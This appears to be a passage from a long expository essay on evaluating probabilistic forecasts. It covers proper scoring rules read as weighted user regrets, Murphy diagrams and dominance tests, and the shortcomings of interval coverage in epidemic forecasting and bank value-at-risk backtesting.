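The reason is easiest to see for a smooth score. Write s₁(p) for the score if the event happens and s₀(p) for the score if it does not. A forecaster who believes q expects q·s₁(p) + (1 − q)·s₀(p) when she states p. For a proper score this is lowest at p = q, so its slope there is zero. Since this holds for every belief,

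p·s₁′(p) + (1 − p)·s₀′(p) = 0

Now define w(p) as s₀′(p)/p. Then s₀′(p) = p·w(p) and s₁′(p) = −(1 − p)·w(p), and adding up the slopes gives

s₀(p) = s₀(0) + ∫ c·w(c) dc, for c from 0 to p
s₁(p) = s₁(1) + ∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc, for c from p to 1

Users with ratios below p protect, so the first integral is the regret of those who protected when the event did not occur. The second is the regret of those who did not protect when it occurred. The weight cannot be negative around any probability, because a forecaster whose own probability was slightly lower would then improve her expected score by reporting a higher one.

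### What the weights mean

The Brier score has s₀(p) = p², so its slope is 2p and its weight is 2 for every ratio. The integrals confirm this:

2 ∫ c dc from 0 to p = p²
2 ∫ (1 − c) dc from p to 1 = (1 − p)²

The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret of users whose ratios are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which does not change rankings.

Other proper scores weight the users differently. The log score has weight 1/(c(1 − c)). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that this weight grows without bound near 0 and 1. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²) and subtracts the result from 1. This score gives the most weight to ratios near 0.5.

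| Score | Weight at c = 0.01 | Weight at c = 0.1 | Weight at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 101 | 11 | 4 |
| Spherical | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks forecasts. A user with one known ratio puts all the weight on it, so the spare-ward ministry's weight, for example, is zero everywhere except at 0.1.

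Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains where such weights could come from. Someone who doesn't yet know which decisions will depend on her probability can weight each ratio by how likely she is to face it, multiplied by the amount at stake, which in the cost-loss model is the preventable loss L. The Brier score fits a person who will be offered a contract that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. Every ratio is then equally likely, and the stake is always $2.

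Few real decisions look like this. For Levinstein, the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a house fire determines how much he would pay for insurance, so the log score is roughly right, except at the extreme, where he would behave the same at one in a million and one in ten million. For rain, he expects his choices about umbrellas and picnics to depend on whether the probability is above or below about 50%, which suits the spherical score. A raisin grower with a cost-loss ratio of 0.03 would need quite different weights for the same rain forecasts.

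### Two storm forecasts

Suppose storms strike on 5 of 100 days and two forecasts are available. Forecast A gives a storm probability of 90% on five days, four of which have storms, and 1% on the other 95, one of which has a storm. Forecast B gives 20% on 30 days, which include all five storm days, and 0% on the other 70. The table adds a third forecast that always gives the historical frequency, 5%.

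A farmer who can pay €1,000 to protect a crop that would otherwise lose €50,000 in a storm has a cost-loss ratio of 0.02. The ratio is 0.5 for a market trader who can pay €1,000 to close a stall that would otherwise lose €2,000.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Always 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.0475 |
| Farmer's expense | €55,000 | €30,000 | €100,000 |
| Trader's expense | €7,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

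A has a far better Brier score than B, and B's score is only slightly better than that of the historical frequency. But the farmer pays almost twice as much with A. She protects on five days, which costs €5,000, and the storm that had a 1% probability under A costs her €50,000. With B she protects on 30 days and loses nothing to storms. The trader is better off with A because B's probabilities are never high enough for him to close the stall, so he takes the loss from all five storms.

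The elementary scores show which forecast each user prefers. The next table gives total regret over the 100 days, in units of L, for a user with ratio c.

| Cost-loss ratio c | Regret with A | Regret with B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 95c | 25c | B |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 1 | 25c | B |
| 0.04 to 0.2 | 1 | 25c | A |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 | 5(1 − c) | A |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 | 5(1 − c) | B |
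| Above 0.9 | 5(1 − c) | 5(1 − c) | Equal |

For most users, A's regret is 1, because it leads them to one false alarm, which costs c, and one missed storm, which costs 1 − c. The average regret over all ratios is 0.92 for A and 2.10 for B. Doubling these averages and dividing by 100 days gives the Brier scores, 0.018 and 0.042.

Switching to the log score would not help the farmer. It puts much more weight on extreme ratios but still ranks A first, by 0.083 to 0.136. Under both scores, users with ratios below 0.04 get too little weight to change the ranking.

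B's two advantages have different causes. For ratios between 0.8 and 0.9, B does better only because A is slightly overconfident. Storms followed A's 90% forecasts four times out of five, so a user with a ratio of 0.85 should not have protected, but A's forecast led her to protect. Relabelling A's 90% forecasts as 80% would remove this advantage. Relabelling would not help the farmer, because the storm that ruined her crop came on one of 95 days for which A gave the same forecast, and 1 in 95 is still below her threshold of 2%.

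*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes a chart, the Brier curve, that separates these two kinds of error. It plots twice the average regret against the cost-loss ratio, so the area under the curve is the Brier score. A second, lower curve shows the regret if every user had chosen the best threshold for that forecast. The area between the curves is the part of the score due to poor calibration, which for A is only 0.0005 of the 0.018.

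Foster and Hart's results suggest that proper scores disagree less about calibration than about how well forecasts distinguish stormy days from calm ones. They prove that a forecasting method that is calibrated by the Brier standard is also calibrated by every other bounded proper score. No user with bounded losses could then gain, in the long run, by following a fixed rule that translates the forecasts into different actions. But they also construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by the spherical score.

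The size of the stakes matters as well as the ratio. The farmer spends €25,000 more with A than with B, while each trader spends €3,000 more with B than with A. A town with one such farmer and eight such traders would spend €111,000 in total with A and €110,000 with B, although eight of the nine users are better off with A. Equal weights on all ratios therefore describe a population only if users with low ratios have no more to lose than users with high ones. If everyone paid the same for protection, a user with a ratio of 0.02 would have 25 times as much to lose as one with a ratio of 0.5.

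### From the Brier score to the CRPS

A numerical outcome contains a yes/no event for every threshold x, namely "the outcome exceeds x". The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all these events, and each Brier score is an even sum over cost-loss ratios, so

CRPS = 2 ∫∫ S_c(P(Y > x), 1{y > x}) dc dx

where P(Y > x) is the forecast probability that the outcome exceeds x. The inner integral covers every ratio from 0 to 1, and the outer integral covers every threshold. In the earlier ensemble example, the forecast gave a probability of 1/3 to exceeding any threshold between 100 and 110 admissions, and 110 patients arrived. The 4.44 that these thresholds added to the CRPS is twice the combined regret of the users with ratios of 1/3 or more, who were all unprotected.

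Adding up in the other order gives the CRPS a more familiar meaning. Fix one ratio c, and treat each threshold as a decision about one more hospital bed. As in the ministry's bed decision, the planner does best to stop at the 1 − c quantile of the forecast, and her regret, in units of L, is the quantile score at level 1 − c. Therefore

CRPS = 2 ∫ (quantile score at level 1 − c) dc

The CRPS is thus twice the average regret of bed planners whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. This average gives the ministry, whose ratio is 0.05, the same weight as a planner who would pay €19,000 for a bed to prevent a loss of €20,000. Few hospitals can be in the second planner's position.

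The weighted interval score (WIS) replaces this continuous range with a handful of planners. With the forecaster's five quantiles and 130 admissions, they have the following regrets:

| Quantile | Planner's cost-loss ratio | Beds prepared | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 92 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 100 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 108 | 16.5 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 120 | 9.5 |

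The WIS for this forecast is twice their average, or 21.2. The ministry's regret, in the last row, makes up 18% of the total. The rest measures errors that would have mattered to planners with other costs.

Not every kind of forecast has a simple list of users. Ehm and colleagues explain that extending the elementary scores to three or more unordered categories does not appear feasible. The two-step method still turns any particular decision about such categories into a proper score, but analysts cannot read a general score as a set of weights on a single ratio.

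### The defence of the CRPS as a measure of value

The link between the CRPS and users' losses can also be an argument for using the score. Palmer and Richardson used this link in 2014 to defend ECMWF's choice of CRPS skill as a headline score. They acknowledged that the formula looks arcane, but called the CRPS "perhaps the simplest single measure of the overall value of a forecasting system". In their account, a forecast's relative economic value, averaged over all cost-loss ratios, equals its Brier skill score, and averaging the Brier skill score over all thresholds gives the skill score based on the CRPS. They contrasted the CRPS with the anomaly correlation, an older measure of how well a forecast's departures from normal conditions match the observed ones, which has no such link to decisions.

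They also gave an example in which perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion. A system with a CRPS skill of 0.2 would then save €20 billion, and doubling the skill from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the saving.

We can test this on the storm forecasts. Forecast A's Brier skill score against the historical frequency is 1 − 0.0184/0.0475, or 0.61, but its relative value, averaged over all ratios from 0 to 1, is only about 0.42. For B, the two numbers are 0.12 and 0.08. The skill score is therefore not the average relative value. But if all users have the same potential loss and their ratios are evenly spaced, their total saving with A is 61% of what they would save with perfect foresight.

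The two numbers differ because users have different amounts to save. Someone with a ratio of 0.05 could save 4.75 L over the 100 days with perfect foresight, since historical frequencies don't help her decide whether to protect. Someone with a ratio of 0.85 could save only 0.75 L, and her relative value with A is −0.33 because she loses money by following it. A plain average counts the two users equally, while the Brier skill score weights each by her possible saving. Richardson had earlier introduced the idea correctly, as a measure of the total saving made by a group of users. A skill of 0.61 is therefore not the share of the possible saving that someone with an unknown ratio can expect.

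Palmer and Richardson describe the CRPS skill score as an average of Brier skill scores, weighted by how often each threshold occurs in the historical record. The exact weight is the Brier score of the reference forecast, o(1 − o), where o is the historical frequency of exceeding the threshold. Thresholds that the outcome exceeds half the time get a weight of 0.25, and those it exceeds 2% of the time get about 0.02. Better forecasts of heavy rain therefore have little effect on the CRPS skill score, even if they matter greatly to people at risk of flooding.

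With these corrections, the arithmetic in the €100 billion example still holds, but only for the even population. If perfect storm forecasts would save that population €100 billion, A would save it €61 billion and B €12 billion. If every user instead had the farmer's ratio of 0.02, A would save €47 billion and B €74 billion.

The defence is most convincing when nobody knows who the users are. The economist Andrew Patton argues that whoever commissions a forecast should name the exact loss function in advance. Ehm and colleagues agree when forecasters are paid or compete for prizes, but they point out that national weather centres serve countless communities at once and that users' costs are often unknown or confidential. In such cases, an evenly weighted score at least corresponds to a definite population of decision makers, unlike the anomaly correlation.

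### Where real users lie

Real cost-loss ratios do not appear to be evenly spread. Richardson collected estimates for decisions ranging from raisin drying to winter road gritting, and they run from 0.01 to 0.125. He also cites a general economic argument by Paul Roebber and Lance Bosart that low ratios are more common than high ones. These studies cover only a few decisions, and no census of forecast users exists. Still, the Brier score puts seven-eighths of its weight on ratios above 0.125, which are higher than any of these estimates.

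Even if all users had low ratios, evenly spaced between 0 and 0.125, storm forecast A would still be better on average, with a regret of 0.96 L against 1.56 L for B. Among orchard owners, whose ratios Richardson puts between 0.02 and 0.05, B would be slightly better, with a regret of 0.88 L against 1 L for A. The Brier score therefore ranks the two forecasts correctly for a wide range of plausible populations, but not for a narrow group that includes the farmer.

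The distribution of users' cost-loss ratios also affects how many ensemble members a weather centre should run. In an idealised study, Richardson found that the Brier skill score gains little when an ensemble grows beyond 30 to 50 members. But for an event with a frequency of 1% and users concentrated at low ratios, the forecasts' value kept rising up to several hundred members. A centre that judged ensembles only by the Brier skill score could conclude that 50 members were enough, and miss gains for users whose potential losses are large relative to the cost of protection. Richardson later repeated the point in his defence of ECMWF's headline score.

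He advised reporting more than one score. The Brier skill score can serve as a rough lower bound on a forecast's value to low-ratio users. He suggested a skill score based on the ROC curve, which measures how well a forecast separates events from non-events at different probability thresholds, as a rough upper bound. For the ECMWF forecasts of heavy rain, the two scores were 0.06 and 0.65, so the assessment depends heavily on who is using the forecast.

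Medical statisticians have objected to the even spread for a similar reason. Flores and colleagues cite Melissa Assel and others, who argue that averaging over all thresholds gives weight to cost ratios that no clinician would find plausible. A doctor might order a biopsy at a probability of 5% or 20%, but would not wait until 90%. Flores and colleagues therefore propose a version of the Brier score that averages regret only over a plausible interval of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

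This removes the implausible users, but the choice of interval can then decide which forecast scores better. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, forecast A has an average regret of 1 L and B has 3.1 L. Between 1% and 5%, A still has 1 L and B has 0.75 L. An evaluator unsure which interval is right could average the two, but Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, shows that an average distribution of thresholds need not give a good guarantee for the worst-served group. The paper derives weights that give the best such guarantee when the true distribution is one of several known candidates. In two simulated experiments, these weights gave a better guarantee than uniform or averaged weights, but the models trained with them did not always perform better.

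## When one forecast is better for every user

If one forecast causes less regret than another at every cost-loss ratio, it ranks first under any set of weights, so the rankings for the farmer, the market trader and the Brier score are the same. Theory guarantees such agreement only under strict conditions.

### If the forecast is the true distribution

The simplest case is a forecast that equals the true distribution of outcomes. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, proved that no other forecast based on the same information can give any user a lower expected loss. This is because the true distribution leads each user to her best action, which is also why any user's loss is a proper score. Clive Granger and Hashem Pesaran independently reached a similar result.

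Diebold and colleagues also proved that no score can rank every pair of incorrect forecast distributions in an order that all users would accept. They compare this result to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

The ministry's choice of how many beds to prepare is a counterexample. Suppose the true distribution of admissions is a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 12.2. One forecaster gets the mean right but doubles the standard deviation to 24.4. Another gets the standard deviation right but puts the mean at 112. The ministry has a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, so it prepares enough beds to cover the 95% quantile of the forecast. That is 140 beds with the first forecast and 132 with the second, when 120 would be best. The ministry's expected cost is about €15,000 above the minimum with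 the first forecast and about €7,000 above with the second.

Another planner pays €1,000 for a bed but loses only €2,000 for each patient without one. Her ratio is 0.5, so she prepares as many beds as the median of the forecast. The first forecast gives her the right number, 100, while the second costs her about €4,000 more. The two planners therefore rank the forecasters in opposite orders.

### If one forecaster knows more

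Real forecasters never know the true distribution, but they can still issue what statisticians call an ideal forecast, the correct distribution given their information. For someone who has only the records of past Julys, the ideal forecast is the long-run distribution of July temperatures. Someone who also has today's weather charts can issue a much sharper ideal forecast.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that if one ideal forecaster knows everything another knows and more, her average score is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. She could have issued the other forecaster's distribution, but under a proper score she expects her own belief to score at least as well. Proper scoring rules include those built from users' losses, so no user can expect to do better with the less informed forecaster. Ehm and colleagues report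 that Tsyplakov later extended the result by showing that an ideal forecaster also beats flawed ones if they have no information that she lacks.

More information does not always help every user. Holzmann and Eulert construct a case in which it changes the forecast distribution but not the quantile a user needs. In terms of beds, suppose that half of all winters have a mean of 100 admissions and a standard deviation of 12.2, and the other half have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 24.4. The 95% quantile is 120 in both kinds of winter. A forecaster who knows which kind is coming will have a better CRPS than one who doesn't, but the ministry will prepare 120 beds whichever forecaster it follows.

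### Why proper scores disagree in practice

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which all scores that reward honest forecasts of the same quantity rank two forecasters the same way. One forecaster must have all of the other's information, both must use correct models, and neither model can have errors from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on the score. Few real comparisons meet all three, because rival teams often have their own data and any model fitted to a few winters has estimation errors.

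In Patton's example, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US inflation had the lowest mean squared error, followed by those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters and then the Michigan survey of consumers. The ranking changed under scores that penalize overestimates more than underestimates, or the reverse, even though a forecaster still does best under each of these scores by reporting her true expected value.

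Imperfect forecasts can also be hard to compare because their errors differ in kind. Ehm and colleagues compare the climatological forecaster with an "unfocused" one, who knows the centre of the true bell curve but puts half of the probability on a second curve centred two units higher or lower. Some users do better with the climatological forecaster and others with the unfocused one. An ideal forecaster, who puts all of the probability on the true curve, is better than both for every user.

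Even two errors of the same size can divide the scores. Suppose the true probability of an event is 80%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. Their expected scores are:

| Score | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 90% | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.170 | 0.170 | Equal |
| Log | 0.526 | 0.545 | 70% |
| Spherical | 0.186 | 0.183 | 90% |

In *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, Machete (2012) proved that this pattern holds for yes/no events in general. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score ranks the less certain one first, the spherical score ranks the more certain one first, and the Brier score ranks them equally.

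This is because the scores weight users differently. The 90% forecast leads users with cost-loss ratios between 0.8 and 0.9 to protect when they should not. The 70% forecast leads those with ratios between 0.7 and 0.8 not to protect when they should. The Brier score weights both groups equally, the log score gives more weight to the group with ratios nearer 1, and the spherical score to the group with ratios nearer 0.5.

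The scores also agree if both forecasts err in the same direction. If the true probability is 80%, a forecast of 90% misleads every user whom a forecast of 85% would mislead, and others too. A forecast that lies between the truth and a rival forecast therefore has the better expected score, a property that Fissler and Ziegel (2018) call order sensitivity in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*. This argument applies to a whole season only if one forecaster's probabilities lie between the truth and her rival's every time.

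Scores can also disagree about whole distributions. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compares a forecast that is too wide with one that is too narrow by the same factor. Suppose two forecasters get the ministry's mean of 100 right but state standard deviations of 24.4 and 6.1 instead of 12.2. The log score ranks the wide forecast first, with 4.24 against 4.73, while the CRPS ranks the narrow one first, with 7.4 against 8.0. The spherical score ranks them equally. Du warns against concluding that a given score always favours wide forecasts or always favours narrow ones.

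Du concludes that evaluators should always report the log score, because it is the only smooth proper score for numerical outcomes that depends solely on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The CRPS can take its best value when the outcome falls in a gap between two peaks, where the forecast put no probability, because the median lies in that gap. This is a serious fault if the user needs to know which outcomes are likely. It matters less to someone planning hospital beds, whose loss depends on how far the number of patients is from the number she prepared for.

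The choice of score also affects forecasts when modellers use it to fit their models. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020) notes that with a correct model and enough data, fitting by any proper score leads to equivalent forecasts. With a wrong model, fitting by the score that matters to the user often helps, but only if the model is flexible enough to respond. In one of the paper's simulations of financial returns, the model's mean was fixed at zero, so its forecasts could not shift towards extreme values, and fitting the model by a score for extremes did not ensure the best forecasts of extremes.

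### Dominance and the Murphy diagram

One imperfect forecast can be better than another for every user, which Ehm and colleagues call forecast dominance. For a yes/no event, a forecast dominates another if its average elementary score (the regret of a user with a given cost-loss ratio) is at least as good at every ratio from 0 to 1. It is then at least as good under every proper scoring rule, because each of these rules is a weighted sum of elementary scores.

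The Murphy diagram, named after Allan Murphy, plots each forecast's average regret against the user's cost-loss ratio. The Brier curve plots the same quantity multiplied by two. If forecast A's curve is never above forecast B's, no user has a reason to choose B. The curves for the two storm forecasts cross at ratios of 0.04 and 0.8, so neither forecast is better for every user.

The curves are made of straight segments that can jump or bend only at the probabilities the forecasters stated. A computer can therefore check past data for dominance by comparing the curves on either side of each stated probability, without testing every ratio.

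Dominance seems to be uncommon. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 world events, using artificial data that imitated a public forecasting survey. In only three of the 45 pairs did one forecaster dominate the other. One forecaster had the lowest regret over a wide range of ratios, but four others were each the sole best at some other ratios. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) also calls dominance a "rare situation".

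For a numerical outcome such as wind speed, users differ in both their cost-loss ratio and the threshold they care about. A Murphy diagram for the 90% quantile fixes the ratio at 0.1 and puts the threshold on the horizontal axis. Each point on the axis represents users who need to know whether the wind will exceed a particular speed, such as 10 or 15 metres per second.

Ehm and colleagues drew such a diagram for forecasts of average wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The forecasts covered 5,136 hours between May and November 2003. The diagram compared a simple autoregressive method, which extrapolates from recent wind speeds, with a regime-switching method, which also changes its equations when the wind pattern changes.

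The 90% quantiles of both methods were well calibrated. The wind speed stayed below them 89.7% of the time with the regime-switching method and 90.9% with the simple one. But the regime-switching quantiles were lower on average, 9.2 metres per second against 9.7, so they gave a tighter upper limit at almost the same reliability. Ehm and colleagues concluded from the Murphy diagram that the regime-switching method was better, and a second diagram, for forecasts of the mean, supported the same conclusion.

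Over 186 quarters, the Survey of Professional Forecasters had lower regret at every cost-loss ratio than a model based on interest rates when estimating the probability that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. Ehm and colleagues attribute this partly to the economists' access to news from within the quarter, which the model did not have. But in a comparison of inflation forecasts over 129 quarters, the professionals did better at low thresholds and a survey of consumers did better at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts had better matched a run of high inflation that lasted until 1992.

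### Noise, many thresholds and crossing curves

Each curve is an average over a limited record, so a small gap between two curves may be due to chance. Ehm and colleagues draw a 95% confidence band around the difference between the curves. In the recession example, the band excludes zero only at low cost-loss ratios, so the professionals' lead at other ratios could be due to chance. In the inflation example, the band includes zero everywhere, so even the crossing of the curves may be due to chance.

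The bands are also valid for only one threshold at a time. If two forecasts were equally good, someone who checked 20 independent thresholds would still find at least one significant gap 64% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so the real rate is lower, but it is still above the intended 5%.

The usual corrections worked poorly in simulations by Barendse and Patton (2022) in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*. A standard joint test, the Wald test, wrongly found a difference up to 50% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard at each threshold, missed too many real differences. Barendse and Patton instead take the largest gap across all thresholds, relative to its noise, and compare it with the largest gaps in thousands of artificial records, made by resampling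 blocks of consecutive periods. This test had error rates close to the intended ones and detected real differences more often than the Bonferroni correction.

Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, use a simpler idea. If two forecasts are equally good, randomly swapping their labels on each occasion should make no systematic difference. The analyst repeats this many times, recording the largest gap each time, and rejects the claim that one forecast dominates the other if the observed gap against that claim is unusually large compared with the recorded ones. The test worked well in simulations, but its validity for dominance depends on an inequality that Ehm and Krüger conjectured but could not prove.

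Failing to reject the hypothesis that forecast A dominates forecast B does not show that A dominates B. With a short record, the data may be compatible both with A dominating B and with B dominating A.

If the curves in a Murphy diagram really do cross, neither forecast is better for every user, however much data there is. The diagram can still show which forecast is better for a group of users whose ratios all lie on one side of the crossing. Barendse and Patton recommend testing only the range of ratios relevant to the users in question, which also makes real differences easier to detect. Storm forecast A is better for all users whose ratios lie between the two crossings, but orchard owners have ratios on both sides of the lower crossing, so the better forecast differs among them.

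## What interval coverage leaves out

A Murphy diagram shows which of two forecasts is better for each user, but official evaluations more often report interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. Coverage is easy to understand and has an obvious target, but it counts every outcome as either a hit or a miss. It doesn't measure how wide the intervals are, which side the misses fall on, how large they are, or when they happen, all of which affect what a hospital or a bank loses.

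### Good coverage with little information

A forecaster can reach 90% coverage without knowing anything about influenza. Suppose she forecasts between zero and infinitely many admissions in nine weeks out of ten, and between −2 and −1 in the tenth. Her intervals contain the true number exactly 90% of the time, but a ministry could not use them to plan hospital beds.

A forecast based on the historical record is more sensible but has the same weakness. The simulation in which Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster with a climatological one also included two others. An "unfocused" forecaster knew the centre of the true bell curve, which had a standard deviation of 1, but put half of the probability on a second curve, one unit too high or too low. The other, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, gave each task at random to one of three students. One always placed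 the centre half a unit too high, another always placed it half a unit too low, and the third overstated the standard deviation by 30%.

In the last column of the table, the ministry prepares beds up to the 95% quantile of each forecast, and one unit equals 10 admissions.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS | Ministry's average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | €20,600 |
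| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | €23,000 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | €22,900 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | €29,200 |

Coverage barely separates the four, but the climatological forecast costs the ministry about €8,500 more each time than the ideal one.

A calibration histogram is a stricter check because it tests every interval at once. The evaluator finds the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution and plots how often each percentile occurs. Calibrated forecasts give a flat histogram. A U shape suggests that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a slope that they are biased. Yet all four forecasters had essentially flat histograms. Every forecast by Hamill's students was wrong, but their errors cancelled out almost completely.

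Gneiting and colleagues therefore added a plot that compares the average forecast distribution with the distribution of all outcomes. It showed that the unfocused forecaster's and Hamill's forecaster's distributions were too spread out on average. The climatological forecaster always passes this check because her forecast is the distribution of all outcomes.

The worse of two real forecasts can also have coverage closer to the nominal level. At the Stateline wind energy centre, the regime-switching method did better in the Murphy diagrams, but its 90% intervals contained 88.4% of outcomes, while the simple autoregressive method's contained 90.4%. The ranking by coverage was reversed for the 50% intervals, which contained 51.2% of outcomes for the regime-switching method and 55.6% for the simple one.

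### The side and size of the misses

Suppose two forecasters each give 90% intervals for 100 weeks, and the ministry prepares as many beds as the upper end of the interval. Both forecasters' intervals contain 90 of the 100 outcomes. Five of forecaster A's misses are 10 admissions below the interval and five are 10 admissions above it, so the ministry is short of beds in five weeks, by 50 beds in total. All ten of forecaster B's misses are 100 admissions above the interval, so the ministry is short by 1,000 beds in total. At €20,000 for each patient without a bed, the shortages cost €1 million with A and €20 million with B.

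Checking each end of the interval separately would catch some of this. Admissions should exceed the upper end of a 90% interval in about five weeks out of 100, and they exceed the upper end of B's in ten. But a forecaster whose intervals miss by 100 admissions five times on each side would pass this check and still leave the ministry 500 beds short in total.

### Misses that cluster in surges

Coverage that is right on average can be too high in calm weeks and too low in surges. Gneiting and colleagues give an example, adapted here to admissions. Suppose half of all weeks are calm, when admissions have a standard deviation of 2 around the expected number, and half are surges, when the standard deviation is 20. Ideal 90% intervals extend 3.3 admissions either side of the centre in calm weeks and 32.9 in surges. Another forecaster's intervals extend 6.4 and 25.7 admissions. They contain almost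 every outcome in calm weeks and 80% in surges, so her overall coverage is 90%.

If the distributions that give these intervals are chosen suitably, her coverage is also right at every other level, and her histogram is flat. Her 90% intervals are 32 admissions wide on average, against 36 for the ideal forecaster. An evaluator looking for the sharpest calibrated forecaster would choose her over the ideal one, although her intervals are too narrow whenever the wards are under pressure.

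Real epidemic forecasts have had similar problems. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, was generally the most reliable, but in November 2020, as the winter wave began, even its one-week-ahead intervals contained fewer than half of the states' outcomes.

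Most models had their highest coverage when cases were lowest. They generally predicted too few cases during rises and too many during declines. If a 95% interval has 50% coverage and every miss is an outcome above the interval, someone who prepares for its upper end will be underprepared in half of all weeks instead of one week in 40.

One model, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% at national, state and county level. But its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its forecasts cover an easier period than those of teams that continued.

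Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that the ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths contained 90% of outcomes over 79 weeks. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, they contained less than 80%. In Louisiana and Michigan, coverage stayed at 95% or more, but only because the intervals were very wide. The forecasts there were too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling.

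Influenza forecasts show a similar pattern. In the US, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in 2022–23 the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. Between October and January, as hospital admissions rose and peaked, only one model kept its coverage above 80%. In England, *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that influenza coverage was usually above the stated 90% but dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

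Evaluators can test whether misses cluster. If one-week-ahead forecasts are ideal, a miss this week does not make a miss next week more likely. Successive four-week-ahead forecasts overlap, so even ideal ones can have related misses up to three weeks apart. This overlap made some clustering in the COVID-19 forecasts unavoidable, but it can't explain why the one-week-ahead intervals failed.

Cramer and colleagues warn that checking coverage only during surges could reward models that regularly predict extreme changes, even though these models would raise many false alarms in other weeks.

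### Counting a bank's bad days

Bank regulators use the same kind of count to help set capital requirements. A bank's 99% value-at-risk is a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Under 1996 rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, supervisors counted the days in a year of about 250 trading days when a bank's loss exceeded this figure. The bank's capital requirement for trading risk was at least three times its value-at-risk, and too many of these days, called exceptions, raised the multiplier.

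| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Addition to the multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | None |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 1 |

A bank with accurate value-at-risk estimates averages 2.5 exceptions a year. If exceptions are independent, it still has an 11% chance of landing in the yellow or red zone. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. One year's count therefore can't reliably identify moderate errors.

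The count also has the weaknesses of interval coverage. If two banks each report a value-at-risk of €10 million and have four exceptions, both stay in the green zone, even if one loses €11 million each time and the other €100 million. The zone is also the same whether the four exceptions come months apart or on four consecutive days, which leaves the bank no time to rebuild its capital.

In 1998 the economist Peter Christoffersen proposed a test for clustering that compares how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows an ordinary day. In the standard version, a test statistic above 3.8 is evidence of clustering. Four exceptions on consecutive days in a 250-day year give about 23, but four on alternate days give only about 0.1, because none immediately follows another. The test can therefore miss exceptions that cluster without falling on consecutive days, so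 supervisors or banks need to check longer gaps as well.

The Basel 3 rules base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, this is almost the same as the 99% value-at-risk (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33). If extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies, expected shortfall is larger than the value-at-risk. It depends on the size of the extreme losses, which a count of exceptions does not measure.

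Expected shortfall is harder to check, however. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017) explain in *Murphy Diagrams* that no score for expected shortfall alone gives a bank a reason to report it honestly. Some scores for expected shortfall and value-at-risk together do give that reason, and they depend on how far a loss exceeds the value-at-risk. Ziegel and colleagues used them to compare three models of daily returns on the American S&P 500 and German DAX stock indices. A model that also used price movements within the day tended to do better than two that used only end-of-day data.

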